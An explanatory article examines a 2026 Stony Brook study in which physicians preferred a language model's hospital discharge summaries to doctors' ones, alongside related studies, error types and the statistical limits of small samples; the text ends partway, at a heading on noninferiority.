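# The Stony Brook study of AI-written hospital discharge summaries

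## What a discharge summary does and how a language model drafts one

In November 2026, Stony Brook University in New York announced that physician reviewers had preferred an AI system's discharge summaries to those of hospital doctors in 95 percent of 60 long hospital stays. The system was a large language model (LLM), which learns from text and can read documents and write new text based on them. According to the university's own statement, *SBU Study* (Gasparino, 2026), the researchers concluded that it could help physicians prepare these summaries faster and more completely.

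### Contents, authors and readers

A hospital doctor writes a discharge summary when a patient leaves, for the patient and the clinicians who take over care. It explains why the patient came in, what the doctors found and did, which medications changed, which problems remain unresolved and what has to happen next. Spangler (2026), in *Study*, a report for the newspaper Newsday, says a summary runs a few pages, or several times that after a long or complicated stay.

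The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires US hospitals to keep a discharge summary that includes at least the outcome of the stay, where the patient went afterwards and the arrangements for follow-up care. *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital* lists the six components that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, asks for: the reason for hospitalization, the significant findings, the procedures and treatment, the patient's condition at discharge, instructions for the patient and family, and the signature of the attending physician (the senior doctor responsible).

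Most of the work goes into the hospital course, the narrative of what happened during the stay. Templates can supply much of the rest. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* explains that the writer has to go back through the entire inpatient record because they can't simply copy the daily progress notes forward. That record is in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file of a patient's notes, results, orders and medications. Writing a summary takes anywhere from 15 minutes to more than an hour, according to Spangler. Rachel Wong, a physician and one of the Stony Brook researchers, told the newspaper that weeks or months of reports "could take hours."

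The most junior doctors in a hospital often write its discharge summaries. In the UK, doctors in their first two years after qualifying may write over 90 percent of them, according to *One template does not fit all* (Boddy, Reeve and colleagues, 2025). At the US teaching hospital in *A Quality Improvement Approach to Improving Discharge Documentation*, trainees of all levels add to the summary during the stay, and one of them signs it, usually on the day the patient leaves. The attending physician then co-signs it and can edit it. The hospital's template has fields for the essential items, but doctors can leave them blank.

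The main reader is whoever looks after the patient next, usually a primary care doctor. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the discharge summary is nearly the only way the hospital communicates with the general practitioner (GP). Most of the physicians in *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* asked for a short to-do list at the top, including pending results and referrals that somebody has to follow up, because they might not have time to read a long document in detail.

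Patients also read the discharge summary, or should be able to. Boddy and colleagues describe good evidence that giving patients a copy improves their understanding and satisfaction, even when the language is technical. But GPs consider the technical language necessary, and patients don't understand some of it, so GPs and patients may eventually need separate documents.

Hospital doctors and GPs also disagree about what makes a good summary. In one study that Boddy and colleagues cite, the two groups disagreed in 44 percent of cases about whether a particular summary was successful. Boddy and colleagues think neither side is wrong, because hospital specialists and GPs use the information for different purposes. So when doctors grade summaries in a study, it matters a good deal which doctors do the grading.

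### Gaps and delays in doctors' summaries

Doctors' own summaries are an uneven standard for judging a language model's. *What makes a "successful" or "unsuccessful" discharge letter?*, a 2021 analysis of discharge letters (the British term for discharge summaries), found that no item appeared in every letter. The reason for admission appeared in 94.4 percent, the diagnosis in 88.8 percent, and a plan for the GP in only 63.5 percent. Even among the letters that GPs judged successful, 61.5 percent mentioned medication changes and only 32.1 percent gave reasons for them.

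Other audits had better results. In *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents*, family physicians graded 68 summaries of their own patients, who had left hospital in 2009 and early 2010. They rated the amount of information on the hospital course ideal in 75.4 percent, and in the rest it was more often too much than too little. Their most common complaint was about the plan for further investigations, which they rated insufficient in 27.7 percent. At the cancer unit in *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital*, 13 of 17 recommended items were present in 95 percent of summaries, while stopped medicines appeared in 62 percent. Some patients presumably had no medicines stopped, so the true gap is smaller than that figure suggests. Together, these audits suggest that doctors usually record what happened but are less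 reliable about recording what changed and what the next doctor should do.

Boddy and colleagues cite research linking incomplete handovers with medication errors, readmissions and deaths, but it is hard to establish how much of this harm the handovers cause, because sicker patients probably have both messier handovers and worse outcomes. Longer summaries aren't necessarily safer, since GPs also complain about irrelevant detail that hides the important points and takes up their time.

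Discharge summaries can also be late. NHS hospitals are contractually required to deliver them electronically within 24 hours of discharge, while the US federal rule gives hospitals 30 days to complete the medical record. According to *The Discharge Dilemma*, staff in the children's department at Basildon Hospital in England found that they had completed 46.5 percent of letters within 24 hours over four months, and the backlog had reached 505 letters by September 2025. Komolafe (2026), in *Timely Completion of Inpatient Discharge Summaries*, checked 50 consecutive discharges from two psychiatric wards in the north of England and found that 76 percent of the summaries were on time.

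Neither audit is a national estimate, and Basildon's team started counting because they already had a backlog. Of the 12 late summaries Komolafe reported, five were late because a doctor had signed the document without completing the final step in the software, one because of staff shortages, and one because a scan report had not arrived. Faster drafting would not have prevented most of those seven delays.

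### A drafting pipeline, step by step

Imperial College Healthcare, an NHS trust with five hospitals in northwest London, built a system that drafts two sections of the discharge summary: the "clinical summary," which corresponds to the hospital course, and the "plan and requested actions." *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the system works from start to finish. TheTRUST used a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was several generations behind what hospitals could use by late 2026, but the steps around the model are less outdated.

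The team began by watching junior doctors write discharge summaries and noting which documents they opened, in what order, and what they took from each. The useful documents were the admission notes, ward round notes, specialist reviews, operation notes and test results. Four junior doctors then picked 52 stays of patients they had cared for in 2023, choosing stays that varied in specialty, complexity and length. The average stay was 15.2 days. The team used 43 of the stays to develop the system and held back the other nine for a final test.

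The first step is to select and clean the notes. Software strips out formatting codes, special characters and empty phrases such as "Report starts/ends here." After the first round of trials, the team also dropped some nursing notes and the notes from board rounds (short team meetings about the patients on a ward), because the doctors agreed that these were less useful for writing a summary.

The team also removed every document that was a discharge summary or close to one. Carenzo and colleagues say they held these back for the evaluation. Removing them also prevents the model from copying the finished summary.

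Next, the software puts the remaining notes in the order staff created them and joins them into one long text. This worked less well in the study than it would on a ward, because the trust had removed names, dates and time stamps from the notes to protect patients' identities. Without those details, the model had trouble working out the sequence of events.

Some records were too long for GPT-4, which could process 128,000 tokens at once (tokens are the word fragments used to measure text length). This limit covered the instructions and the answer as well as the notes. When a record went over the limit, the software cut it into five pieces that overlapped by 1,000 tokens, so that a sentence at a cut would stay whole in at least one piece. It then passed each piece to GPT-4 with an instruction to delete duplicated information without changing the wording or the order. Finally, it joined the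 five outputs and used them in place of the original record. This is a weak point in the design, because anything the model wrongly deletes is gone before the drafting starts.

The software then inserts one patient's notes into the prompt template, a fixed set of instructions for the model. Doctors and data scientists wrote the template over three rounds, following the Royal College of Physicians' guidelines and the NHS standard for discharge summaries. One instruction is to spell out medical abbreviations. From the second round on, the template also included four worked examples. Each of the four doctors had chosen one, the best case from their share of the first round. This technique, known as few-shot prompting, gives the model a pattern to follow without retraining.

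Finally, GPT-4 generates the text. The model's standard content filter classed some of the clinical language as violent and blocked the prompts, so the team had to set up its own filter.

A doctor read each draft along with the notes and said whether they would be willing to sign it. In the first round, the doctors said yes to 23 of 43 drafts. In the second, they said yes to 21 of 39, "yes with minor changes" to 11, and no to 7. The share of refusals fell from 47 to 18 percent, but part of that improvement came from the form, which offered the "minor changes" option only in the second round.

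For the nine held-out stays, the doctors would have signed three drafts as written and five with minor changes, and they refused one. The headline figure of 89 percent acceptable therefore includes the five drafts that needed editing. The doctors rated the clinical summary and the plan each accurate in seven of the nine drafts. They found all nine clear and concise, and rated none as having a high risk of harm.

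The study covered only nine cases, too few to give precise estimates. With one refusal in nine, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from 2 to 43 percent. Only one doctor graded each draft, so we can't tell whether a colleague would have agreed, and the graders had helped design the prompt. They graded only the model's text, so we also don't know whether the doctors' original summaries would have done any better. (Imperial's later comparison covered 1,294 stays.) The study does show that the pipeline runs on real, messy hospital records and often produces something a junior doctor would sign after a little editing.

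In three of the nine test cases, the doctor said they would have needed to ask the team that treated the patient because the notes didn't contain enough information. A model can't recover the missing information by reading the notes more carefully. Staff seldom record that a task is finished, so the model has to guess which actions are still outstanding. Advice that specialists give over the phone often isn't recorded either. Carenzo and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Ando and colleagues in which 39 percent of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the record, with up to 11 percent from the doctor's memory.

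### Three kinds of error

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) sorted the mistakes in model-written text into three types, which much of the later evidence also uses. An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the record that the summary leaves out. An inaccuracy is a fact from the record that the summary states wrongly. A hallucination is a statement in the summary that nothing in the record supports.

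The following patient is invented, and so is the summary.

| Day | Invented record |
|---|---|
| 1 | Woman, 74, admitted with pneumonia. Usual medicines: apixaban 5 mg twice a day (a blood thinner) and ramipril 5 mg once a day (for blood pressure). Antibiotics started. |
| 2 | Blood tests show worse kidney function. Ramipril stopped. |
| 3 | CT scan shows a 9 mm nodule in the right lung. Radiologist advises a repeat scan in three months. |
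| 5 | Kidney function back to normal. Ramipril restarted at 2.5 mg once a day. |
| 6 | Breathing well. Home today. |

> Invented summary: A 74-year-old woman came in with pneumonia and recovered on antibiotics. Her doctors stopped ramipril on day 2 because her kidney function had worsened, and later restarted it at 5 mg once a day. She continues apixaban 5 mg twice a day. She has a cardiology appointment in two weeks.

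The ramipril dose is an inaccuracy because the doctors restarted the drug at 2.5 mg. The cardiology appointment is a hallucination because nobody in the record arranged one. The missing lung nodule is an omission, probably the most dangerous of the three errors. If the GP never hears about the nodule, the repeat scan may never happen, and a cancer could grow for months.

An omission is also the hardest error to catch. A doctor who checks the summary line by line against the record will find the wrong dose on day 5 and see that the record doesn't mention the appointment, but no line of the summary will lead them to the nodule. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) points out that an omission leaves the checker with no fixed set of claims to verify. The checker has to read the whole record, decide which facts matter, and then see whether the summary covers them.

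The middle step requires judgment. Nearly everyone would call the missing nodule an omission. The summary also leaves out that kidney function returned to normal, and two careful doctors might disagree about whether that counts. A GP could guess it from the restarted ramipril but might want it confirmed before raising the dose. A count of omissions therefore depends on what the counter considers relevant, much more than a count of wrong doses does.

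The wrong dose, "ramipril 5 mg once a day", also came from the record. It was correct on day 1 but had since gone out of date.

### Why long stays are harder

Out-of-date facts accumulate in a patient's notes as a stay goes on. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) describes how clinical notes become repetitive because staff use templates, paste text from one note into another and carry yesterday's note forward into today's. If the invented patient had stayed three weeks and her doctors had carried the admission medicines list forward every morning, the old ramipril dose would appear about twenty times and the new one perhaps once. A tired doctor skimming the file could make the same mistake as the model.

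The more obvious difficulty is the amount of text. Lin and colleagues collected the notes from 5,000 internal medicine stays of more than 24 hours at a large academic hospital. The notes contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay. The researchers used a model to label how each sentence related to the hospital course the doctor wrote. Only 5.9 percent of the sentences, or about 34 per stay, stated a fact that the doctor included directly. Another 30.5 percent were indirectly related to the narrative, and 63.5 percent were unrelated. A very long stay can produce thousands of notes, according to *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026).

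Long stays also tend to involve more people. Carenzo and colleagues point out that a whole team provides hospital care and that no single clinician may have seen all of it, yet one person often has to write the summary. Specialists sometimes leave conflicting plans, as when the kidney and heart teams want different things, and the Imperial model did not always combine such plans well. Abbreviations can also mean different things in different specialties. "PT" can stand for physiotherapy, prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test) or patient.

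The reader needs more detail about a complicated case. Boddy and colleagues write that a standard template works well for a young adult who goes home after a routine tonsillectomy, but badly for a patient whose doctors spent the stay adjusting a diuretic, a drug that clears excess fluid. The GP will have to review that drug later and would like to know which doses the hospital tried and how the patient responded. A hospital doctor who has never worked in general practice may see those details as clutter and cut them.

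The first obstacle for language models used to be the length of the patient's record. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (Rodrigues and Lopes, 2025) tested five models, all now old, that could process between 4,096 tokens (Meta's Llama 2) and a million (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro), with GPT-4 at 128,000. When a record doesn't fit, a developer can crop it and risk losing something critical. Alternatively, one model can pick out the key sentences for a second model to turn into prose. This handles long records better, but the second model has to infer how the extracted sentences were connected.

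A million tokens can hold the records of most hospital stays, so space matters less than it did. But Carenzo and colleagues distinguish the limit a developer advertises from a model's effective context window, the amount of text it can make good use of, and they expect complex cases with many documents to strain it. Their study leaves the question open, because they found no significant link between length of stay and willingness to sign, but 48 drafts were too few to detect anything but a large effect.

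Much of the earlier research avoided the problem. Rodrigues and Lopes left out every admission whose notes ran past 7,600 tokens so that the smallest models could process the notes, which cut their pool from 47,006 admissions to 21,339. Several other groups working with real hospital records limited their samples to shorter stays, emergency visits or a single disease.

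## The Stony Brook study: design, results and limits

The Stony Brook researchers compared discharge summaries written by doctors with those written by a language model for 60 internal medicine stays at Stony Brook University Hospital, each lasting 7 to 21 days. Earlier groups had mostly left out such cases. This account is based on the university's statement of November 2, 2026, by Gasparino, and Spangler's Newsday article of November 7.

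### How the comparison worked

The study was retrospective, using records of patients who had already gone home, so nobody's care depended on what the model wrote. The model was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI described as state-of-the-art when it was released in December 2025. The researchers told Spangler they had taken special security measures to protect the patients' data.

Clinicians helped design the drafting process around the information that physicians need after a patient leaves. The process organized the patient's records and produced a summary within a few minutes. Gasparino doesn't describe the individual steps, so we can't compare them with Imperial's, where much of the work went into choosing and cleaning the notes. The study tested GPT-5.2 together with this process, so a hospital that gave the same model a raw record and a one-line instruction might get considerably worse summaries.

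Primary care physicians and hospitalists (doctors who specialize in caring for patients in hospital) reviewed the summaries. Including both groups was a good decision, because hospitalists alone could have favored summaries that suit hospitalists.

The doctors wrote their summaries during ordinary working days, presumably with other patients waiting and no idea that anyone would later grade the result. The model's summaries came from a process that researchers had built for the purpose. The comparison is fair for judging whether the model can produce better documents than the hospital gets now, but it doesn't show how well a doctor could do with an unhurried hour and a good template.

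### The results and the headline

The reviewers preferred the model's summary in 95 percent of the stays. They also scored the model's summaries higher for overall quality, readability, accuracy and completeness, and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them. The primary care physicians thought the model's versions were clearer and more helpful for planning follow-up, and would be easier to go over with patients and their caregivers. Their views carry some weight because primary care physicians have to work from these summaries.

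Both kinds of summary contained errors. The reviewers estimated how severe the resulting harm might be and how likely it was. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the doctors and the model on either measure.

Newsday reported in a headline that "AI beats doctors" at making simpler and more concise "posthospital care plans." It also gave the article a milder title, about AI making doctors' work easier and better. "Beats" is fair for a 95 percent preference, but "care plans" is misleading because the model only summarized decisions that doctors had already made. The claim that the summaries were simpler and more concise comes from an interview with Rachel Wong, one of the researchers, although the readability scores are consistent with it.

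Spangler also writes that the model made "fewer errors or omissions" than the doctors. The result for omissions is clear enough. For errors, Gasparino reports a higher accuracy score, which isn't the same as a lower count. A reviewer could reasonably give a better accuracy score to a summary with three trivial errors than to one with a single wrong dose. Neither article's text gives an error count for the model or the doctors.

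### What 60 stays can establish

If each stay produced one verdict, 95 percent means 57 of 60. Luck can't explain the result, because if the reviewers had chosen by tossing a coin, the chance of 57 or more verdicts for the model would have been about 3 in 100 trillion.

It's harder to say how close the true figure is to 95 percent, meaning the figure we would get from a very large number of similar stays. The textbook formula for a 95 percent confidence interval takes the observed share p, the number of cases n and the constant z = 1.96:

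p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.95 and n = 60, the formula gives a range of 89.5 to 100.5 percent, which extends past the maximum possible value of 100. The formula assumes that the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given amount. That assumption is inaccurate when p is close to 0 or 1 and the sample is small.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by pulling the center of the range toward 50 percent:

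(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 57 of 60, the interval is (0.982 ± 0.064) / 1.064, or about 86 to 98 percent. The model's summary would fail to win in about one stay out of seven at the low end and one out of 60 at the high end. It wins most of the time in either case, so the preference result is solid even with a sample this small.

The assumption of one verdict per stay may be wrong. Gasparino describes a "paired assessment by hospitalists and primary care physicians," which could mean that one doctor of each kind judged every stay. There would then be 120 verdicts, and 114 of 120 gives a narrower interval of about 90 to 98 percent. But two doctors who read the same pair of documents will tend to agree, so their 120 verdicts contain less information than verdicts on 120 different stays would. The result also depends on how the researchers combined the verdicts,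 which neither source explains. Counting a win only when both doctors preferred the model's summary is a much stricter test than averaging their votes.

The interval also accounts only for chance differences in which patients were sampled. All 60 were in one hospital and one branch of medicine. At another hospital, the true figure could fall well outside the range if doctors write better summaries or records are messier.

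A sample of 60 is much less informative about rare errors. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous fault, such as listing another patient's allergy, never appeared in the 60 model summaries. If the fault's true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 60 independent cases is (1 − p)⁶⁰. At a rate of 5 percent, that is still 4.6 percent, so a fault that occurs in nearly one summary out of 20 could go undetected in a study of this size.

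The usual shortcut is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event doesn't occur in n cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to 3/n. For 60 cases, the upper limit is 5 percent, so a hospital with 1,000 long stays a year could have up to 50 summaries with the fault. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 summaries without the fault.

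### Why "no significant difference" in harm doesn't show equal safety

The harm result is the easiest part of the study to misread. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two groups didn't differ. When the data aren't surprising enough, the test hasn't confirmed that the groups are the same, because this kind of analysis can only provide evidence against the assumption of no difference (Halsey, 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*).

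A hypothetical example shows how large a difference a study of 60 stays could miss. Suppose that in 6 stays only the doctor's summary contained a potentially harmful error, in 12 only the model's did, and in the other 42 either both did or neither did. The model would have produced 6 more summaries with such errors than the doctors, but McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, gives a p-value of 0.24, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the doctors' count stayed at 6, the model's would have to reach 17 for the difference to be statistically significant.

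The confidence interval is more useful here. In the invented example, the model's rate of harmful summaries is 10 percentage points higher than the doctors', with a 95 percent interval from about 4 points lower to 24 points higher. The model could therefore be slightly safer than doctors or much more dangerous, so the result does not show that the two are equally safe.

Researchers can show that two methods are about equally safe with an equivalence test, one of the tools Halsey recommends. They first decide how large a difference in harm would matter to patients, say 2 percentage points, and then check whether the data rule out any larger difference. If harm is as rare as one would hope, the test needs many more than 60 stays. Neither Gasparino nor Spangler mentions an equivalence test or gives a confidence interval for harm.

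The study's reviewers estimated severity and likelihood, which can be more sensitive than a yes-or-no count. The real analysis may therefore have had a better chance of finding a difference than the one in my simplified example.

The lack of a difference in harm could also hide an advantage for the model. Gasparino describes the harm as "associated with those errors," which suggests that the reviewers scored each error separately. If a doctor's summary had four errors and a model's had one, all equally serious, the average harm per error would be the same, but the patient with the doctor's summary would face four risks instead of one. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a University of California, San Francisco study, avoids this ambiguity by scoring harm both per error and per summary.

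So the harm result is compatible with the model being safer, equally safe or more dangerous. It is still somewhat reassuring, because the study would probably have detected a very large increase in harm.

### Drafting time and doctors' time

The university's statement opens by concluding that AI could help physicians prepare summaries "more efficiently," and Spangler writes of "reducing the human workload." The evidence is that the process produced a draft within a few minutes, while doctors may need an hour or more to write a summary of a long stay. Those few minutes don't include the time doctors would need to check and correct the draft. Neither source reports that anyone measured that time, and because the study was retrospective, no doctors used the drafts on a ward.

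How much time an AI draft saves depends on how carefully the doctor checks it. Suppose a doctor spends 40 minutes reading the record and 20 minutes writing the summary. A draft removes most of the writing, but the doctor still has to read the record to be sure that nothing important is missing, so the draft saves at most 20 minutes, minus the time spent on corrections. Skimming the draft and signing it would save nearly the whole hour, but would skip the check that the researchers call essential.

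A doctor who has looked after the patient all week would need to read less than that, because they already know much of the patient's history, while one who took over the ward yesterday would need to read more. Doctors' own impressions of the time saved are also unreliable. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in which the actual time saved was modest compared with the reduction in effort that physicians perceived.

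It is therefore reasonable to hope that the model will improve efficiency at Stony Brook, but the study didn't test this. Neither source describes a test of whether doctors would catch the model's errors before signing.

### The group's earlier study with GPT-4o

Stony Brook researchers had run a similar comparison two years earlier. In *Towards Inpatient Discharge Summary Automation via Large Language Models* (2024), they used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a version of Microsoft's Azure cloud service that complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Hospital faculty in internal medicine scored summaries by doctors and by the model for quality, readability and conciseness, and factuality and completeness. They also looked for hallucinations and omissions and judged their effect on safety.

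GPT-4o's summaries did significantly better than the doctors' on quality, readability and conciseness, and were comparable on factuality and completeness. They cost very little to produce. In the 2026 study, the model's summaries also scored higher for accuracy and completeness, and reviewers found fewer omissions in them.

The newer model probably explains part of the difference, since models have improved at tasks like tracking what changed over a two-week record. But the two studies differ in other ways. The later one included primary care physicians among its reviewers, and they may notice different gaps than hospital faculty do. It also used a process that clinicians had helped design, and a better selection of notes could reduce omissions with any model.

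The difficulty of the cases may also matter. The 2026 study included only stays of at least a week, and doctors' summaries may get worse as stays get longer. A model can overtake the doctors on completeness because it has improved or because the doctors have a harder job. Separating these explanations would require running both models on the same 60 records with the same instructions and giving the results to the same reviewers. Neither account of the 2026 study mentions such a comparison.

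The two studies together weaken one explanation of the 95 percent figure, that reviewers liked the model's smoother writing and let it raise all their other scores. If they had, GPT-4o should have gained on factuality and completeness too. It had the advantage in readability, but the hospital faculty still rated it no better than comparable on the facts. Other reviewers might be less careful, but this is modest evidence that doctors can judge a summary's completeness separately from its writing.

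### What the researchers and an outside expert made of it

Wong, a clinical associate professor at Stony Brook's medical school, told Spangler that clear communication is especially important when patients leave hospital because they are vulnerable then, and information is more likely to get lost over a long stay. She also thinks the hours doctors spend going through reports could be better spent with patients or calling families. In her view, the model summarizes in a clear way "that won't miss things." That claim goes beyond the result, because the reviewers found fewer omissions in the model's summaries but still found some.

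Fusheng Wang, a computer scientist and another of the study's corresponding authors, said the technology "is not a problem anymore." He thinks the remaining challenges are in implementation, since hospitals need protocols for using the models and have to maintain and evaluate them over time. He expects more research, including pilot programs, before hospitals adopt the models widely, and he said doctors must stay involved and remain responsible for diagnoses.

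Wang is right that implementation needs work, but the two sides are harder to separate than he suggests. The model's summaries still contained errors. Imperial's doctors found that some of the information a good summary needs never enters the record, so a hospital has to change how staff document care before any model can include it. A hospital that replaces GPT-5.2 with a newer model also can't assume that the Stony Brook scores still apply, because the new model may be better on average but fail on a kind of case that the old one handled well.

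Daniel Morgan, a physician and epidemiologist at the University of Maryland who had no part in the study, called it "a good study, rigorously done." Morgan, who has published on medical AI, thought commercial applications were possible within 6 to 18 months. He said doctors spend two or three times as long in front of a screen as talking to patients. He described the model as taking over administrative tasks that doctors dislike and "don't do all that well," rather than taking over medicine.

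Morgan's distinction is a useful corrective to the "beats doctors" headline, but writing a discharge summary isn't purely administrative. Deciding whether a 9 mm lung nodule belongs in the first paragraph is a medical judgment. A commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which the urgent care journal JUCM summarized, took a similar view of the burden: AI-written reports seem inevitable and could relieve some of the paperwork that contributes to burnout if hospitals introduce them thoughtfully and connect them to the right data.

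The researchers' written conclusion is more cautious than most of these remarks. They wrote that their findings support the potential of "thoughtfully implemented LLM-assisted summarization" to reduce cognitive burden and improve transitions of care, with clinicians still overseeing and verifying the text. They were proposing that the model write a draft for a doctor to check, but the study compared the model's summaries with the doctors'. It did not compare doctors who had a draft with doctors who didn't.

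### What the two sources leave open

Neither Gasparino nor Spangler says whether the ratings were blinded, so the reviewers may have known which summary a doctor had written. If they did, enthusiasm for the technology or distrust of it could have biased their ratings. Blinding is also hard here, because if one summary has uniform headings and full sentences and the other has typos and unexplained abbreviations, most physicians will guess correctly which one a doctor wrote. A thorough study would ask the reviewers to guess and report how often they were right.

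An even bigger gap concerns which documents the reviewers could see. To judge accuracy, a reviewer needs the patient's record. Without it, they can see where two summaries contradict each other, but they can't tell which one is right, and they will miss any fact that both leave out. In the invented case of the woman with pneumonia, a reviewer who saw only the summary would have no reason to doubt the 5 mg dose of ramipril. The accuracy and completeness scores, the omission findings and the harm estimates all depend on the record in this way, unlike the scores for readability and usefulness.

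Checking everything properly would have been a lot of work, because stays of one to three weeks produce long records and there were 60 of them. The researchers may well have had reviewers do this, or given them a shorter set of key documents, but it isn't clear from the two accounts.

Several smaller questions also affect how far to trust the results:

- How did the researchers choose the 60 stays? A random sample would support the confidence interval above. A hand-picked one would not.
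- How many reviewers were there, did they work at Stony Brook, and had any of them helped to design the drafting process?
- Did the model's input include the doctor's finished discharge summary, or an earlier draft of it? Imperial's team removed such documents.
- Did the input include test results that arrived after the patient had left? The doctor who wrote the original summary may not have had them.
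- Did the reviewers see unedited drafts, exactly as the model generated them?

The two accounts also don't separate inaccuracies from hallucinations, though both report omissions separately. A doctor deciding how to check a draft would want to know the difference. If most of the model's errors are outdated doses, the medication list deserves the closest look, but if the model sometimes invents appointments, the doctor has to check that every arrangement in the follow-up plan exists.

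## Other studies in which doctors rated both versions

Three other research groups have run blinded comparisons, in which doctors scored discharge summaries by physicians and by a language model without knowing which was which. None got a result as lopsided as the 95 percent preference at Stony Brook. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the reviewers in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* had no clear preference. At the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues found that the two versions had equal total scores but that reviewers trusted the doctors' versions more (*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, 2026). The third group, at Imperial College London, reported that the model's summaries did clearly better.

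| | San Francisco | Groningen | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| Stays | 100, with both versions of each | 292, with both versions of each | 1,294, with one version of each |
| Length of stay | 3 to 6 days | Not reported | Median 3.0 days |
| Reviewers | 22 attending physicians | 8 clinicians, half of them junior | 12 doctors who routinely write summaries |
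| Blinded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewers had the record | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | No clear preference; more errors and higher overall harm scores for the model | Equal total scores; both reviewers trusted 85.3 percent of the model's summaries and 95.5 percent of the doctors' | Acceptable with at most minor changes: 92 percent of the model's, 70 percent of the doctors' |

### Two draws

The UCSF team randomly picked its 100 stays from patients who had spent 3 to 6 days under the hospital medicine service between 2019 and 2022. It chose short stays partly because the reviewers would have to read all the notes. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, wrote the narrative part of each summary from those notes.

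Fourteen of the 22 reviewers were hospitalists, and the rest were primary care doctors and physicians from skilled nursing facilities, where some patients recover after a hospital stay. Two hospitalists checked each pair of narratives against the notes, listed the errors and scored the potential harm from 0 to 7. Those two hospitalists and two of the other physicians also rated the quality of both narratives from 1 to 5 and said which they preferred.

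The average quality score was 3.67 for the model and 3.77 for the doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's narratives were more concise (4.01 against 3.70) and more coherent (4.16 against 4.01), but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13). All three kinds of reviewer found them less comprehensive, so the lower score doesn't just reflect the details hospitalists prefer.

The model also made more errors, 2.91 per narrative against the doctors' 1.82. Omissions accounted for most of the difference, while hallucinations were about equally common in both sets. The average harm score per error was nearly the same, at 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the doctors. The most serious errors, those with the potential for permanent harm, were about equally common, with six in the model's 100 narratives and five in the doctors'.

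The reviewers also gave each narrative an overall harm score, which averaged 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for the doctors. Both averages are low, since a score of 1 means potential for mild distress or inconvenience. But the model's average is more than twice the doctors', presumably because its narratives contained more errors. Comparing only the harm per error would have shown no difference.

Mehri and colleagues tested a tool that Epic Systems, the maker of the hospital's EHR software, sells for drafting the hospital course. In April 2025 it ran on GPT-4o. Epic had written the prompt and kept it secret. The hospital couldn't change it, so the tool used the same prompt for patients in 16 departments, from dentistry to neurology. The tool received the clinical notes, the problem list and some basic data. It received test results and scan findings only if somebody had mentioned them in a note.

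The hospital discharged 1,065 patients in the week of the study, and 300 of them had a finished letter from a doctor. The team excluded eight of these, six because the tool generated nothing. Excluding those six is reasonable in a study of text quality, but on a ward a doctor would have to write the missing letters. Letters that doctors finish promptly may come from simpler stays. Mehri and colleagues couldn't compare the included patients with the rest, so they don't rule out selection bias.

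Two reviewers read each pair, in random order, and scored both versions from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Both versions had a median total of 14 out of 15. The model's median was lower than the doctors' for completeness (4.5 against 5.0), higher for conciseness (5.0 against 4.5), and the same for correctness (5.0).

Adding up the three scores gives conciseness the same weight as completeness. If the invented patient's summary left out her lung nodule, it might lose a point for completeness and gain one for conciseness. Its total would stay the same, though few GPs would think the shorter length made up for the omission.

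The reviewers also said whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use, and they trusted the doctors' summaries more often. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 279 of the 292 cases and the model's in 249. Both rejected the model's version in nine cases, and they never both rejected a doctor's. Of the 584 individual verdicts on each set of summaries, 13 rejected the doctor's version and 52 rejected the model's. A gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

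Some of the distrust had an obvious cause. Twenty of the model's summaries, or 6.8 percent, scored 2 or lower for completeness, and the researchers went through these to see what was missing:

| Missing from the summary | Cases out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Clinical course | 10 |
| Management plan | 9 |
| Additional diagnostic tests | 7 |
| Diagnosis or working diagnosis | 5 |
| Treatment | 5 |
| Medication | 5 |
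| Medical history | 4 |
| Follow-up or discharge advice | 2 |
| Physical examination | 1 |
| Laboratory results | 1 |

Because the tool's whole purpose is to describe the clinical course, leaving it out is much harder to excuse than leaving out the medical history, which might not matter much if it appears elsewhere in the letter.

The length of the summaries may explain the gaps. The doctors' summaries averaged 204 words and ranged from 40 to 966 depending on the patient. The model's averaged 124 words and never exceeded 176. The software allowed summaries many times longer, so the limit must have come from the prompt or the model itself. About 120 words may be enough to summarize a routine tonsillectomy, but they are too few for three weeks of heart failure treatment.

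Whether a short summary leaves out something important is partly a matter of opinion, and reviewers also agreed less about the completeness of the model's summaries than of the doctors'. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.74 for the model's summaries and 0.88 for the doctors', where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Noninferiority and the London result

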